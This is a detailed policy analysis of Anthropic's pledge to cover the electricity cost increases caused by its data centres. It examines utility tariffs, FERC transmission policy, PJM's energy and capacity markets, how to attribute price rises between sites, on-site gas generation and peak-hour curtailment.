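The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) warned that the tariff could drive data centres to other states, but there is little sign of that so far. AEP Ohio's parent company, which operates in several states, had contracts for 84 gigawatts of large loads by October 2026. This was a 22% increase, mainly due to a single 10.4-gigawatt project in Ohio. The company also raised its five-year investment plan to $100 billion, according to Howland's *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (2026). Ohio's regulators have since tightened the rules by requiring data centres to tell AEP Ohio before they increase their electricity use, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit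 data center power cost increase* (2026).

AEP Ohio's terms would reduce the stranded cost in the example but not eliminate it. If the data centre closed after eight years of a 12-year contract, it would owe four more years of minimum charges, but $180 million of the line's cost would still be unpaid when the contract ended. The tariff also doesn't fully protect people outside AEP Ohio's area. Neighbouring utilities complained to the commission that if AEP built regional lines for data centres that never arrived, they would have to pay part of the cost under PJM's formula.

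### Charging one customer more than its tariff

Anthropic can't raise its own bill just by asking the utility, which may generally charge only the prices in its approved tariff or in a contract that its regulator allows, and may not discriminate unduly between similar customers. A utility can charge one customer more if the regulator approves, as Kentucky's commission did at Hawesville. Many utilities also accept an upfront payment for construction, which keeps the cost out of other customers' rates.

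High-voltage lines are harder, because FERC regulates transmission rates. Since 1994 its policy has been that a utility may charge a transmission customer for a share of the existing network or for the cost of expanding it, whichever is higher, but not for both. This would allow the second row in the table above but not the third. The policy grew out of a case in which Pennsylvania Electric wanted to charge a power generator in two ways for the same congested line, which FERC saw as charging twice.

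Peskoe argues that this reasoning doesn't fit data centres, which use the whole network and also need new equipment. He notes that the 1994 policy lets utilities price separate facilities differently, and that FERC approved a version of this for a wind farm in 2014. In a filing, the Joint Consumer Advocates, from three states, add that the ban on charging for both the network and new equipment is FERC's own policy, which no appeals court has required it to apply. I see no good reason to think FERC lacks the power to change it.

 

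Large users may resist some charges for grid infrastructure. Microsoft has said it is fully committed to paying for infrastructure for its data centres, but it objected at FERC when ATC, a Wisconsin transmission company, proposed a minimum transmission charge. According to Utility Dive, Microsoft argued that large customers could pay twice while ordinary customers might still have to pay for the same facilities.

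The rules may soon change. In May 2026 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) asked FERC to make data centres pay all network upgrade costs upfront, with appropriate credits, as well as charges for using the system. In June FirstEnergy proposed that data centres pay for their transmission connections under a method borrowed from gas pipelines (Howland 2026, *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay for transmission interconnection*). Later that month FERC ordered six regional grid operators either to justify how they assign these costs or to propose changes, according to Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*.

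Advocates from five states complained that the order to PJM did not address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The grid operators filed their proposals in November. PJM's would study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, new generating capacity and clearer cost information (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

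Until FERC settles the question, Anthropic may need another way to pay in some places. It could fund a credit on other customers' bills, for example, though the state commission would probably have to approve how the utility distributed the money.

### Whether utilities already require what Anthropic promises

Anthropic's pledge on grid upgrades largely repeats existing obligations at sites like Hawesville, where the power contract already makes the data centre pay for new equipment. This will be true in more places if regulators continue to make large users pay for their own substations and lines, as the Columbia study found they increasingly do.

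A tariff like AEP Ohio's mainly ensures that a data centre keeps paying its ordinary share. In the example, that share of the upgrade is $3.6 million a year, and an 85% minimum would guarantee about $3.1 million of it. Anthropic has promised to pay the full $36 million. It has also promised to cover the effect of its demand on market prices, which a minimum payment for wires does not offset.

However, the tariff protects AEP Ohio's customers from stranded costs better than the pledge does, because the tariff has a fixed term, an exit fee and security that the utility can claim. Theseus could combine the two by signing a contract that commits it to paying the full cost of each upgrade and to providing security for the unpaid balance until the utility has recovered it. In the example, the security would be $300 million when the line opens and would fall by $10 million a year.

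## Price rises caused by a data centre's demand

A data centre can raise other people's bills even if it pays for every line and substation it needs. More expensive power plants have to run to meet its demand, and everyone who buys in the same market pays the higher price. Covering these price increases could cost Anthropic far more than paying for grid upgrades.

The grid operator PJM is the best example because it runs both an hourly energy market and a capacity market, and an independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, publishes detailed figures on both.

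### The hourly energy market

Plant owners offer PJM a quantity of power for each hour at a stated price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough to meet demand. The last offer it accepts sets the price for the hour, and every plant that runs receives that price, even if it offered a lower one. The offers below are invented.

| Type of plant | Available | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|
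| Nuclear, wind and solar | 50,000 MW | $10 |
| Efficient gas | 50,000 MW | $35 |
| Coal and older gas | 20,000 MW | $55 |
| Oil and other rarely used plants | 10,000 MW | $150 |

If customers need 99,500 MW in a given hour, efficient gas plants meet the last of that demand and the price is $35 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A data centre that draws 1,000 MW raises demand to 100,500 MW, so PJM needs the older plants and the price rises to $55. The other customers use the same amount of power but pay $20 more per MWh, or $1.99 million more in total for that hour. The data centre pays $55,000 for its electricity.

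Real offers rise in much smaller steps, so 1,000 MW of new demand usually moves the price by much less than $20, and may hardly move it on a mild night. The effect is greatest when supply is tight. If the other customers had needed 119,500 MW, the site's demand would have brought in the $150 plants and cost those customers $11.4 million in an hour. A data centre runs day and night, so its yearly effect is the sum of 8,760 hourly effects, and a few hundred hours may account for most of the total.

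PJM's customers used about 811 million MWh in 2025, according to the January edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). At that level of use, the average rise of 0.02 cents per kWh assumed earlier would cost them about $160 million a year.

A data centre's effect on prices also depends on its location. PJM calculates separate prices for thousands of points on its grid, because when a line is full, cheap power can't get through and a more expensive plant on the far side has to run instead. A data centre on the far side of a full line can raise local prices sharply while barely affecting the rest of the region. In Data Center Alley, the cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, high-voltage lines exceeded their limits for several hours on 26 May 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics' August *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

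### The capacity market

A plant that runs on only a few very hot or cold days a year may not cover its costs from energy sales, so PJM also runs a capacity market. The auction works like this:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year, which runs from June to May, and adds a reserve. It currently aims for 20% more generating capacity than peak demand, so that it should run short on no more than one day in ten years.
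2. Plant owners offer capacity at a price. PJM counts only part of each plant's full output, depending on how reliably it expects that type of plant to run when supplies are tight.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, up to the point where they meet a demand curve. The curve sets how much PJM will pay at each level of reserves, and it pays more when reserves are thin.
4. Every accepted plant receives the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day. Utilities and retail suppliers pay according to their customers' share of peak demand, and pass the cost on.

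A new data centre's expected demand raises the forecast, so PJM tries to buy more capacity and the price goes up. PJM normally holds the capacity auction about three years before the capacity is needed.

PJM's capacity price was $28.92 per MW-day for the year that began in June 2024 and $269.92 for the next. It has since stayed above $320, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) for New Jersey's utility regulator. The price would have risen further without a cap that PJM introduced for four auctions in coordination with the governors of its 13 states (PJM, 2026).

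The third of those auctions was held in July 2026, for the year from June 2028. PJM bought 138,318 MW at the $325 cap, at a total cost of $16.4 billion, and still fell 6,831 MW short of its target, according to its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). PJM estimated that without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois, and the total cost would have been $13.3 billion higher.

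Both households and businesses pay these prices. An energy company executive estimated that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer would rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028, Utility Dive reported.

### How to estimate the sum owed

The usual method is to rerun the market without the data centre, using the same offers from power plants, and compare the two prices:

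sum owed = (price with the site − price without it) × other customers' purchases

Suppose a 1,000 MW site raises the price by $5 per MW-day in a 130,000 MW capacity market. The other customers, who buy the remaining 129,000 MW, would pay about $235 million more a year. A household that draws 3 kilowatts at the time of peak demand would pay about $5.50 of that, or less than 50 cents a month.

Anthropic would owe $235 million a year if the pledge covered everyone who buys in the market. If it covered only the local utility's customers, and they bear 5% of the cost, Anthropic would owe about $12 million a year. Costs in the energy market would have to be calculated the same way for each hour of the year and added to either figure.

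Not every customer pays the auction price. Some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts that fix what they pay. For this reason, PJM warns that the $16.4 billion is not what customers will pay. If such arrangements covered 30% of the other customers' purchases, the $235 million would fall to about $165 million. That figure would rise again as the contracts expired and buyers replaced them at the new price.

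A rerun also assumes that plant owners would have made the same offers in a market without the data centre. PJM noted this weakness in its own simulation without the cap. The assumption is reasonable for a single auction but not over several years, because some old plants stay open only when prices are high.

### What the market monitor's reruns show

Monitoring Analytics has rerun PJM's last four capacity auctions without data centres. In the July 2026 auction, data centres accounted for $6.3 billion (38%) of the $16.4 billion total, according to Monitoring Analytics' July *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Over the four auctions, they added $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total.

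These are the best figures available, but they need adjusting before they are applied to a pledge like Anthropic's, because they measure the increase in PJM's total capacity costs, part of which data centres pay themselves. The July auction assumed 21,470 MW of data centre demand, about 13% of the forecast peak. If data centres pay 13% of total capacity costs, their share is about $2.1 billion, and the increase for everyone else is about $4.2 billion.

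The price cap also makes the effect look smaller. The first two auctions account for about $16.6 billion of the $29.4 billion and the last two for $12.8 billion, although the forecasts for the last two included almost twice as much data centre demand. The cap held down the actual price but did not prevent the shortage, which now results in thinner reserves.

Most of the effect came from data centres that had not yet been built. Utility Dive reported that data centres added $6.5 billion to the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion of it from unbuilt ones. Over three auctions, the monitor's figure for demand above existing data centre use was $21.3 billion. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) gives $47 billion in its headline as the cost of unbuilt data centres, but that is roughly the cost of all capacity in those auctions. If a Theseus site entered the forecast and never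 opened, customers would still have paid for it, and it is not clear that Anthropic's pledge would cover them.

Data centres account for only part of the rise in capacity prices. Without them, the July auction would still have cost about $10 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for the year that began in June 2024. Old plants have closed, and in 2025 PJM began to count less of many plants' output as reliable.

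Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, put most of the blame on PJM. They rebuilt its reliability model for the research firm SemiAnalysis and estimated that errors in the original had cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their account and the monitor's can both be right, because the same data centres would have raised the price less if PJM had counted more supply. The $12 billion therefore can't be added to the monitor's figures.

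#### Energy prices

The monitor's estimates cover only the capacity market. Its president, Joseph Bowring, said customers are also paying higher energy and transmission costs because of data centres, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). The monitor has not published a comparable total for those costs.

The wholesale cost of power in PJM, including energy, capacity and transmission, rose from $79.57 per MWh in the first seven months of 2025 to $116.53 in the same months of 2026. Energy accounted for about $24 of that $37 increase. Monitoring Analytics calculated that data centres' effect on the capacity market made up $10.48 of the $116.53, or 9%. A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $10 a month for that effect if its supplier passed on the average cost.

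The headline of E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) overstates data centres' role. The 76% compares the first quarter of 2026 with a year earlier, and the quarter included Winter Storm Fern, when gas was expensive and major lines were overloaded. In the first half of the year, fuel explained 35% of the rise in PJM's real-time energy price. Another 45% came from a penalty, normally $2,000 per MWh, that PJM builds into the price when a line is over its limit and no plant can relieve it. PJM often triggered the penalty by lowering a line's limit, and PJM's market monitor considers about 94% of those cases mistaken. Data centres probably helped to fill some of the lines, but any estimate of their effect would have to separate it from the effects of the weather and PJM's decisions.

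### One site or all of them

The July auction shows how badly a one-site estimate can go wrong. If PJM had removed a single 1,000 MW data centre from the forecast, it would still have been nearly 6,000 MW short, and the price would almost certainly have stayed at the $325 cap. By the formula above, the site cost other customers nothing. It even saved them roughly $100 million, because without it PJM would have bought the same capacity at the same price and the other customers would have had to pay the site's share. The same calculation would give this result for every data centre of that size, even though together they added billions of dollars in costs.

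The opposite error can occur when the price isn't at a cap. Suppose a market has room for one more data centre at $200 per MW-day, but two arrive and the price rises to $210. Removing either one would bring the price back to $200, so each company's rerun shows that its own site caused the full $10 increase. If both paid in full, customers would receive twice what they had lost. If each company assumed that it had arrived first, neither would owe anything.

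The monitor's rerun of the December 2025 auction raises the same problem. The calculation adds existing data centres first, while supply is still plentiful, so they seem to have added only $0.3 billion and unbuilt ones $6.2 billion. But a megawatt of demand uses the same amount of capacity whether the data centre is old or new. Splitting the $6.5 billion in proportion to megawatts would assign about $1.5 billion to existing data centres and $5 billion to unbuilt ones.

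The choice between these methods can't be made on technical grounds alone. Economists sometimes use the Shapley value, which averages a participant's effect over every possible order of arrival. The resulting shares always add up to the joint effect, but calculating them takes a great many reruns, and the method would be hard to explain to ratepayers. Equal charges per megawatt also add up to the joint effect and are much simpler. With equal charges, a 1,000 MW site's share of the $4.2 billion that other customers will pay after the July auction is just under $200 million, and a local utility that bears 5% of the cost would get about $10 million.

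Anthropic's wording most naturally means comparing the actual price with what the price would have been without its own data centres. When the market price is at its cap, removing one company's demand might not lower it, so Anthropic could owe nothing. It would be fairer for each company to cover a share of the increase they caused together, because otherwise none of them would be responsible for it.

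### Where the money goes, and for how long

In the hourly example, the extra power cost $45,000 to generate, while the other customers paid almost $2 million more. The rest went to plant owners, including owners of nuclear plants and wind farms whose costs had not changed. For the country as a whole, most of the price effect is therefore a transfer from customers to plant owners rather than a waste of resources. But the pledge is about what consumers pay, so Anthropic would owe the full amount, minus whatever customers get back. Where a regulated utility owns power plants and credits their market revenue to its customers, higher prices may cost those customers much less.

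High prices should also attract new plants, which would bring prices down again, but so far this has hardly happened in PJM. Although the price had been roughly ten times its 2024 level for several auctions, the July auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and expansions of existing ones. The previous auction secured 774 MW from new, expanded and reactivated plants.

Lahvis and colleagues found several reasons. Permits and suitable sites are hard to obtain, and worldwide demand for gas turbines and other equipment has raised costs and lengthened waits. The auction guarantees a price for only one year, which is a weak basis for financing a plant that takes decades to pay off. Investors don't know how many data centres will arrive or what rules PJM will have by then. PJM also held the July auction only about 23 months before the delivery year, which left developers little time to build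 in response.

The amount Anthropic owes should therefore change from year to year. A site could push prices up for several years and have little effect once new plants open. A single payment based on the first year would then be too high, while a promise that expired after two or three years would probably cover too little. Rerunning the estimate each year would capture these changes, although each estimate would be more speculative than the last, since nobody can observe which plants would have opened or closed without the data centre.

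### Prices near data centres

In 2025, Bloomberg compared wholesale electricity prices at tens of thousands of US locations with prices five years earlier and found increases of up to 267% near data centres, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). That increase would raise a price of $30 per MWh to $110. According to a blog's summary, *Bloomberg Finds AI Data Centers Fueling America’s Energy Bill Crisis* (2025), the 267% figure is an extreme and compares prices for a single month, and about 75% of the largest increases occurred within 50 miles of a dense cluster of data centres.

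This pattern would appear if data centres were raising prices, but also if they tended to locate where prices were rising anyway. Developers like to build near large cities and major power lines, and lines around cities are often congested for other reasons. The 75% is also hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for places where prices rose little. If 60% of those places were also within 50 miles of a cluster, nearness would explain very little. The comparison also starts from 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand and gas was unusually cheap.

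A better test would follow similar places over several years and check whether their prices diverged after a data centre opened in one of them. Even that test would miss any increase the places share, because a data centre in a regional market can raise prices both nearby and far away. Bloomberg's comparison could therefore overstate the local effect of data centres and still capture little of their regional effect, which may cost customers more in total.

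The 267% figure also applies to wholesale prices, not to bills. Energy makes up $80 of the $197 sample bill, and many suppliers buy it under contracts that delay or reduce the effect of market price changes.

### States where demand grew

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle. In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used regressions to relate retail prices in different states to possible causes, such as gas prices, storms, wildfires and growth in electricity use. Between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew most and generally rose in states where it shrank. That relationship was among the most stable in the study, according to the American Public Power Association.

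The likely explanation, as with the E3 and EPRI results discussed earlier, is that new customers share the fixed costs of the network. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) explains that most of the recent growth in costs came from transmission and distribution, while extra generation was fairly cheap. Low prices may also partly cause demand growth, because companies that use a lot of electricity prefer states where it is cheap.

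The March 2026 presentation reported that large amounts of data centre demand did not seem to change the conclusion, but warned that "the past may not be a prelude" and gave PJM as the example. The laboratory's newest data are consistent with that warning. Average retail prices rose 2.5% after inflation in 2025, whereas in earlier years they had roughly kept pace with inflation, according to E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*. The increase was still modest, leaving prices 3% higher than in 2019 and 6% lower than in 2010, according to preliminary figures in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle's *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*.

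The Berkeley study and the market monitor's analysis cover periods that barely overlap. The study's comparison runs from 2019 to 2024, ending before PJM's first very expensive capacity year began in June 2025. Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, reported that capacity cost PJM's customers $4.16 per MWh in May 2025 and $18.12 in June.

State averages can also mislead because power markets cross state lines. New Jersey's customers buy power in the same market as Virginia's, so demand from Virginia's data centres can raise bills in New Jersey. A state-by-state comparison would show higher prices in New Jersey without matching growth in its own electricity use, which could make growth look more beneficial than it is. This probably mattered little before 2025 but could distort later editions of the study.

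A data centre can also lower one part of the bill while raising another. In the earlier grid example, a site that paid for its own upgrade and a tenth of the existing network saved its utility's other customers $20 million a year. If it also raised their capacity costs by $12 million, they would still save a net $8 million. Customers of other utilities would pay the remaining $223 million of the increase in capacity costs and save nothing. A study of the local utility alone would therefore find that the data centre had lowered bills, even though it had raised them across the whole market. Anthropic has not said whether it would subtract such savings from what it owes, or whether a saving in one place could offset an increase in another.

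### What an estimate for a Theseus site would need

An estimate would have to start with the site's location, grid connection and expected hourly power use. In PJM, the analyst would also need to know how much of that demand each auction's forecast included, and from which year. Monitoring Analytics could rerun the auctions much better than an outside consultant, because the details of power plants' offers are confidential when they matter most. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to pay for the site's separate effect or a share of the joint effect, which customers to include, and how to treat fixed-price contracts and savings on the network.

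The method would differ elsewhere. In most of Texas, a rerun would cover only energy prices, including the very high prices when power is scarce. In Georgia, an analyst would instead compare the regulated utility's fuel and power plant costs with and without the site.

PJM's rules may also change before a Theseus site opens. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 PJM proposed to stop buying capacity for large data centres that don't bring their own. If federal regulators approve this, a new site might have almost no effect on the capacity price, though it would still affect energy prices. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it removed data centres from the forecast.

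Bowring has argued that, under PJM's current rules, technology companies can't keep promises to protect customers, and that only a separate auction for data centres would work. That is right if the aim is to stop the price from rising. But Anthropic promised to cover the increase, which it could do by refunding customers afterwards if somebody calculates the amount. By early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor anyone else appeared to have published an estimate of that amount for a Theseus site.

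## New power plants and lower use at peak hours

Anthropic will owe less if its data centres raise electricity prices less. In the February commitments, it proposed to limit the increases by bringing new power plants online to match its demand and by cutting its power use when the grid is under strain.

### When a power plant counts as new

A plant counts as "net-new" only if it adds supply that would not otherwise have existed, so a contract with an existing plant doesn't qualify. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), reports that regulators approved a deal in May 2026 for a 1,099 MW gas plant to supply a 760 MW data centre in Freestone County, Texas. When the data centre runs at full power, the plant has at most 339 MW left for everyone else.

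Texas reviews many such deals if the plant was already operating in September 2025. Under the two it had approved by May, the data centre must cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of an instruction from the grid operator, and the plant must return its full output to the grid. That protects other customers from blackouts, but they still have a smaller supply to buy from the rest of the year.

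A power plant that was planned but not yet built is harder to judge. The Information describes a Texas site where Intersect, a power developer that Google has since bought, had meant to use renewable power to make hydrogen. Google has said its projects with Intersect add generating capacity to the grid instead of taking it away. If the hydrogen plant would have used all the power, Google's claim is fair, because other customers were never going to get it. If Intersect would have sold the power to the grid, the data centre has taken supply that other customers would otherwise have received.

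By the same test, a contract that keeps an old plant from closing helps ratepayers, though it is debatable whether Anthropic could call the plant's output "net-new" generation.

Even a plant that is clearly additional can leave a gap:

- **Timing.** If a 500 MW data centre opens in 2028 and its solar farm opens in 2031, other customers pay the higher price for three years. In PJM they could pay for longer, because the capacity auction counts a data centre's demand before it opens.
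- **Place.** A wind farm in Texas does almost nothing for prices in Ohio, since very little power can flow between the two grids.
- **Hours.** A solar farm might average a quarter of its maximum output over a year. Matching the annual use of a 500 MW data centre would then take 2,000 MW of panels, which would produce far more than the site needs at noon and nothing at midnight. Prices might fall at midday while the site still raised them every evening.

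Anthropic has not said whether it will match its demand hour by hour or over a whole year. Hourly matching would be much better for ratepayers but much more expensive.

The size of a new power plant also matters. A 30 MW solar plant is under construction beside Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents. In a critical blog post, *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all*, Joshi puts the data centre's electricity use at roughly 2.9 terawatt-hours a year and the solar plant's output at about 0.05, which is less than 2% of that.

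### What a plant on the site changes

Many developers now build gas plants at their data centres, mainly because it is faster. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) describes long waits for grid connections, gas turbines on back order, and clean plants that can run at any hour but are still expensive. Waiting costs an AI company more than the plant does. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for one gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion, while that computing can earn $100 billion a year, enough to cover the cost of the plant in under three weeks.

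An on-site power plant can also protect ratepayers from higher costs, but how much depends on the grid connection the data centre keeps. The table below is for a 1,000 MW data centre, and its first three rows follow examples from Holbrook and colleagues.

| Arrangement | On-site plant | Maximum draw from the grid | Usual draw at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly grid power | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 750 MW |
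| Mostly on-site, full grid backup | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | None |
| Mostly on-site, partial grid backup | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | None |
| Off-grid | More than 1,000 MW | None | None |

In the second row, the site normally has no effect on the hourly price of power. But the utility still has to build lines that can carry 1,000 MW, and someone has to keep power plants ready in case the site needs them. If the on-site plant fails on the hottest afternoon of the year, the data centre's whole demand reaches the grid when power is most expensive. With partial backup, the site could draw only 250 MW from the grid and would have to shut down most of its computers.

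Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that a data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia, lost power from its on-site gas plant in the summer of 2026 and ran on diesel generators for nearly 24 hours. AI computing also strains the equipment because its power use can jump by megawatts within milliseconds, and gas turbines have cracked at the Colossus data centre.

An off-grid data centre spares ratepayers the cost of grid upgrades and has no direct effect on the power market. But it contributes nothing to the cost of the existing network, so the utility's other customers miss out on the savings that a large new user can bring.

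These arrangements may not last. Many developers rely on on-site gas generators until the utility can connect the site, then keep them as backup, as happened at Colossus 1. If a Theseus site did the same, the pledge might cost Anthropic little in the site's first few years and a great deal after that.

### Gas prices

On-site plants still compete with other buyers for gas. In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said it expected "increased competition among users for the same natural gas supply and pipeline capacity" in areas that allow on-site generation, Hong reported in Fortune's *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (2026). Pipeline capacity was the greater worry, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026). The US has plenty of gas, but a full pipeline can make it expensive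 in one area even when it is cheap nearby.

Gas plants often set the price of electricity, so higher gas prices raise people's power bills. An efficient gas plant burns roughly 7 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas to make a megawatt-hour. If a data centre's demand for gas raised the local price by $0.50 per MMBtu, power from that plant would cost $3.50 more per megawatt-hour. The sample household's bill would rise by up to $3.50 a month, even though the data centre took no power from the grid.

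The pledge should cover that $3.50, since it is an electricity price increase caused by the site. It would not cover an increase in the household's gas heating bill.

A data centre supplied by the grid would also raise demand for gas, because gas plants elsewhere would generate more power to serve it. On-site generation concentrates that demand on one pipeline, and it often uses generators that burn more gas for the same power.

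### Anthropic's gas generators

In late September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, the Financial Times reported on 8 November (summarised for The Next Web in Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). The seller, OnePWR Solutions of San Antonio, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, then took over the orders and the installation work. The newspaper called the deal the largest known purchase of power equipment by an AI company. Both companies declined to comment.

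OnePWR's financial adviser separately announced a $3.4 billion sale to an unnamed "frontier AI lab", which supports the report. Fortune expects the generators to become available within two years.

It is less certain that the generators add to the country's power supply. Generators are scarce, and another buyer might have taken over the orders if Anthropic had not. That buyer would probably have been another data centre, because Holbrook and colleagues find that utilities rarely buy engines of this kind and prefer large turbines. The purchase probably still reduces demand on the grid that ratepayers share, since a data centre without generators would have needed grid power. Running all 1.7 gigawatts would take about 340 million cubic feet of gas a day, judging by a fuel contract for similar engines that Holbrook and colleagues describe.

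Anthropic has other gas deals. Holbrook and colleagues report an order for 300 to 500 MW of generating capacity from the generator company Enchanted Rock, and more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation at Anthropic's largest Texas campus.

Anthropic also disclosed in the stock market filing that some planned data centres will depend on their own gas plants and that it will pay for the fuel. Global Data Center Hub reports that these costs have no cap and that some of the power and data centre contracts run for an initial 20 years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) notes that this commitment is separate from the pledge. The fuel terms protect Anthropic's landlords, not other electricity customers, if gas becomes expensive.

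None of this is publicly tied to Theseus. Nobody has reported where the OnePWR generators will go, Anthropic did not connect its fuel terms to that purchase, and the Theseus partners have not said how they will power their sites.

#### How much of its power will come from on-site gas

The best available estimate is that on-site gas would supply 2.5 gigawatts, or about 25%, of the power for Anthropic's data centres. The estimate comes from Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered*, published on 16 November 2026, which lists the data centres the group could link to Anthropic and works out how each would get its power. The rest would come from the grid, so most of Anthropic's demand would still affect market prices even with all these generators.

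Anthropic had contracted 15 gigawatts of computing by October, but the group could tie only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts to particular sites. The 2.5 gigawatts is about a quarter of the 9.6 gigawatts and 17% of the 15, so the group overstated what it could measure when it described this as a quarter of Anthropic's contracted power. The share could rise or fall once the remaining sites are known, and it could fall at existing sites as grid connections arrive.

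For grid power, the group asked which plants would run harder because of Anthropic's demand, which is the right question for estimating both price effects and emissions. It concluded that about 87% of Anthropic's US power in 2028 would come from gas and 11% from coal, counting both on-site and grid power. The near-term result includes no wind or solar because existing wind and solar farms can't produce more when a data centre opens, and the group found no commitment by Anthropic to new renewable power in the United States, though it found some in Norway and Canada. Latitude Media reported that Anthropic told investors clean energy "may not be available in the quantities or on the timelines we require".

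### Cheaper bills and dirtier air

The same estimate puts emissions from Anthropic's power use at 17 to 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2028, with a middle figure of 32 million. California's power plants emitted 31.1 million tonnes in 2024. The range is wide because nobody outside the company knows how heavily it will use its data centres.

On-site gas accounts for only part of that total, and it isn't always worse for the climate than the grid. A gas engine at the data centre probably emits less carbon dioxide than an old coal plant but more than an efficient gas plant, so the effect depends on which plant the grid would have run instead. Better Data Center Project found that 80% of the on-site capacity serving Anthropic uses engines and simple turbines, which waste more fuel than the best grid plants.

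The clearer harm is local air pollution. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Holbrook and colleagues use an illustrative emissions rate for engines with pollution controls. At that rate, a 250 MW plant running all year would emit about 241 tons of nitrogen oxides, and the whole 1.7 gigawatts would emit about 1,640 tons. Generating power on site rather than at a distant plant releases the exhaust close to the data centre's neighbours, many of whom object.

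Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico cut its expected nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92% by replacing its planned turbines with fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. The fuel cells still emit carbon dioxide.

Anthropic could therefore keep its pledge on electricity prices while exposing people who live near the site to noise and fumes. Their bills would be lower than if the site had used the grid, but they would save no more than a household 100 miles away. The February commitments include a general promise to address environmental impacts, but Anthropic set no limit on air pollution.

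### Why a few hours matter so much

Curtailment avoids some of this trade-off because it reduces demand on power plants everywhere. It works because a grid is built for its busiest hours. Lines and substations must be able to carry peak flow, and the capacity auction buys enough supply to meet peak demand, so some of the equipment is idle for most of the year.

The hourly market works in a similar way. In the earlier example, a 1,000 MW data centre forced PJM to call on oil plants in an hour when supply was tight, which cost other customers $11.4 million. If the data centre had halved its draw for that hour, the cheaper plants could have met all the demand and those customers would have paid nothing extra.

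A data centre can reduce its draw in several ways:

- It can slow or pause work that can wait, such as training a model, and finish it later.
- It can send users' requests to a data centre elsewhere. This helps only if the other site is on a grid with power to spare.
- It can run on batteries and recharge them at night. A 250 MW cut for four hours takes 1,000 megawatt-hours of storage, and a long winter storm would drain it.
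- It can start its own generators, which keeps the computers running but brings back the pollution. Air permits may limit the hours.

Duke University's *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) is the best-known estimate of how much new demand grids could take on if new users cut back at peak hours. The researchers added a constant new load to hourly demand on 22 large US grids, which together serve about 95% of the country's peak demand. They assumed the new users would cut back whenever the total would otherwise exceed the grid's past seasonal peak. If those users gave up 0.25% of the electricity they could use in a year, the grids could take on about 76 gigawatts of new demand. At 0.5%, they could take on 98 gigawatts. Anthropic forecasts that the whole US AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts.

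Giving up 0.25% is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. In practice, the cuts would be partial, last around two hours each and total about 85 hours a year.

The Duke result is a rough upper limit. The researchers did not model congested lines, and a data centre served by one might have to cut back much more often. They also studied whether the grid could serve the new demand, not how it would affect prices. Outside the peak hours, 76 gigawatts of extra demand would still require more expensive plants to run, and Anthropic would still have to cover the price increase.

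### Trials and the cost of switching off

In a 2025 field trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the start-up Emerald AI used software to control a cluster of 256 AI chips at a commercial data centre. The software slowed or paused jobs that could wait and protected the rest. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that power use fell by 25% for three hours when electricity demand was high, while the jobs stayed within agreed performance limits. The trial is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it would work at a site like Colossus 1, which has hundreds of times as many chips and may have little work that can wait when demand for Claude is high.

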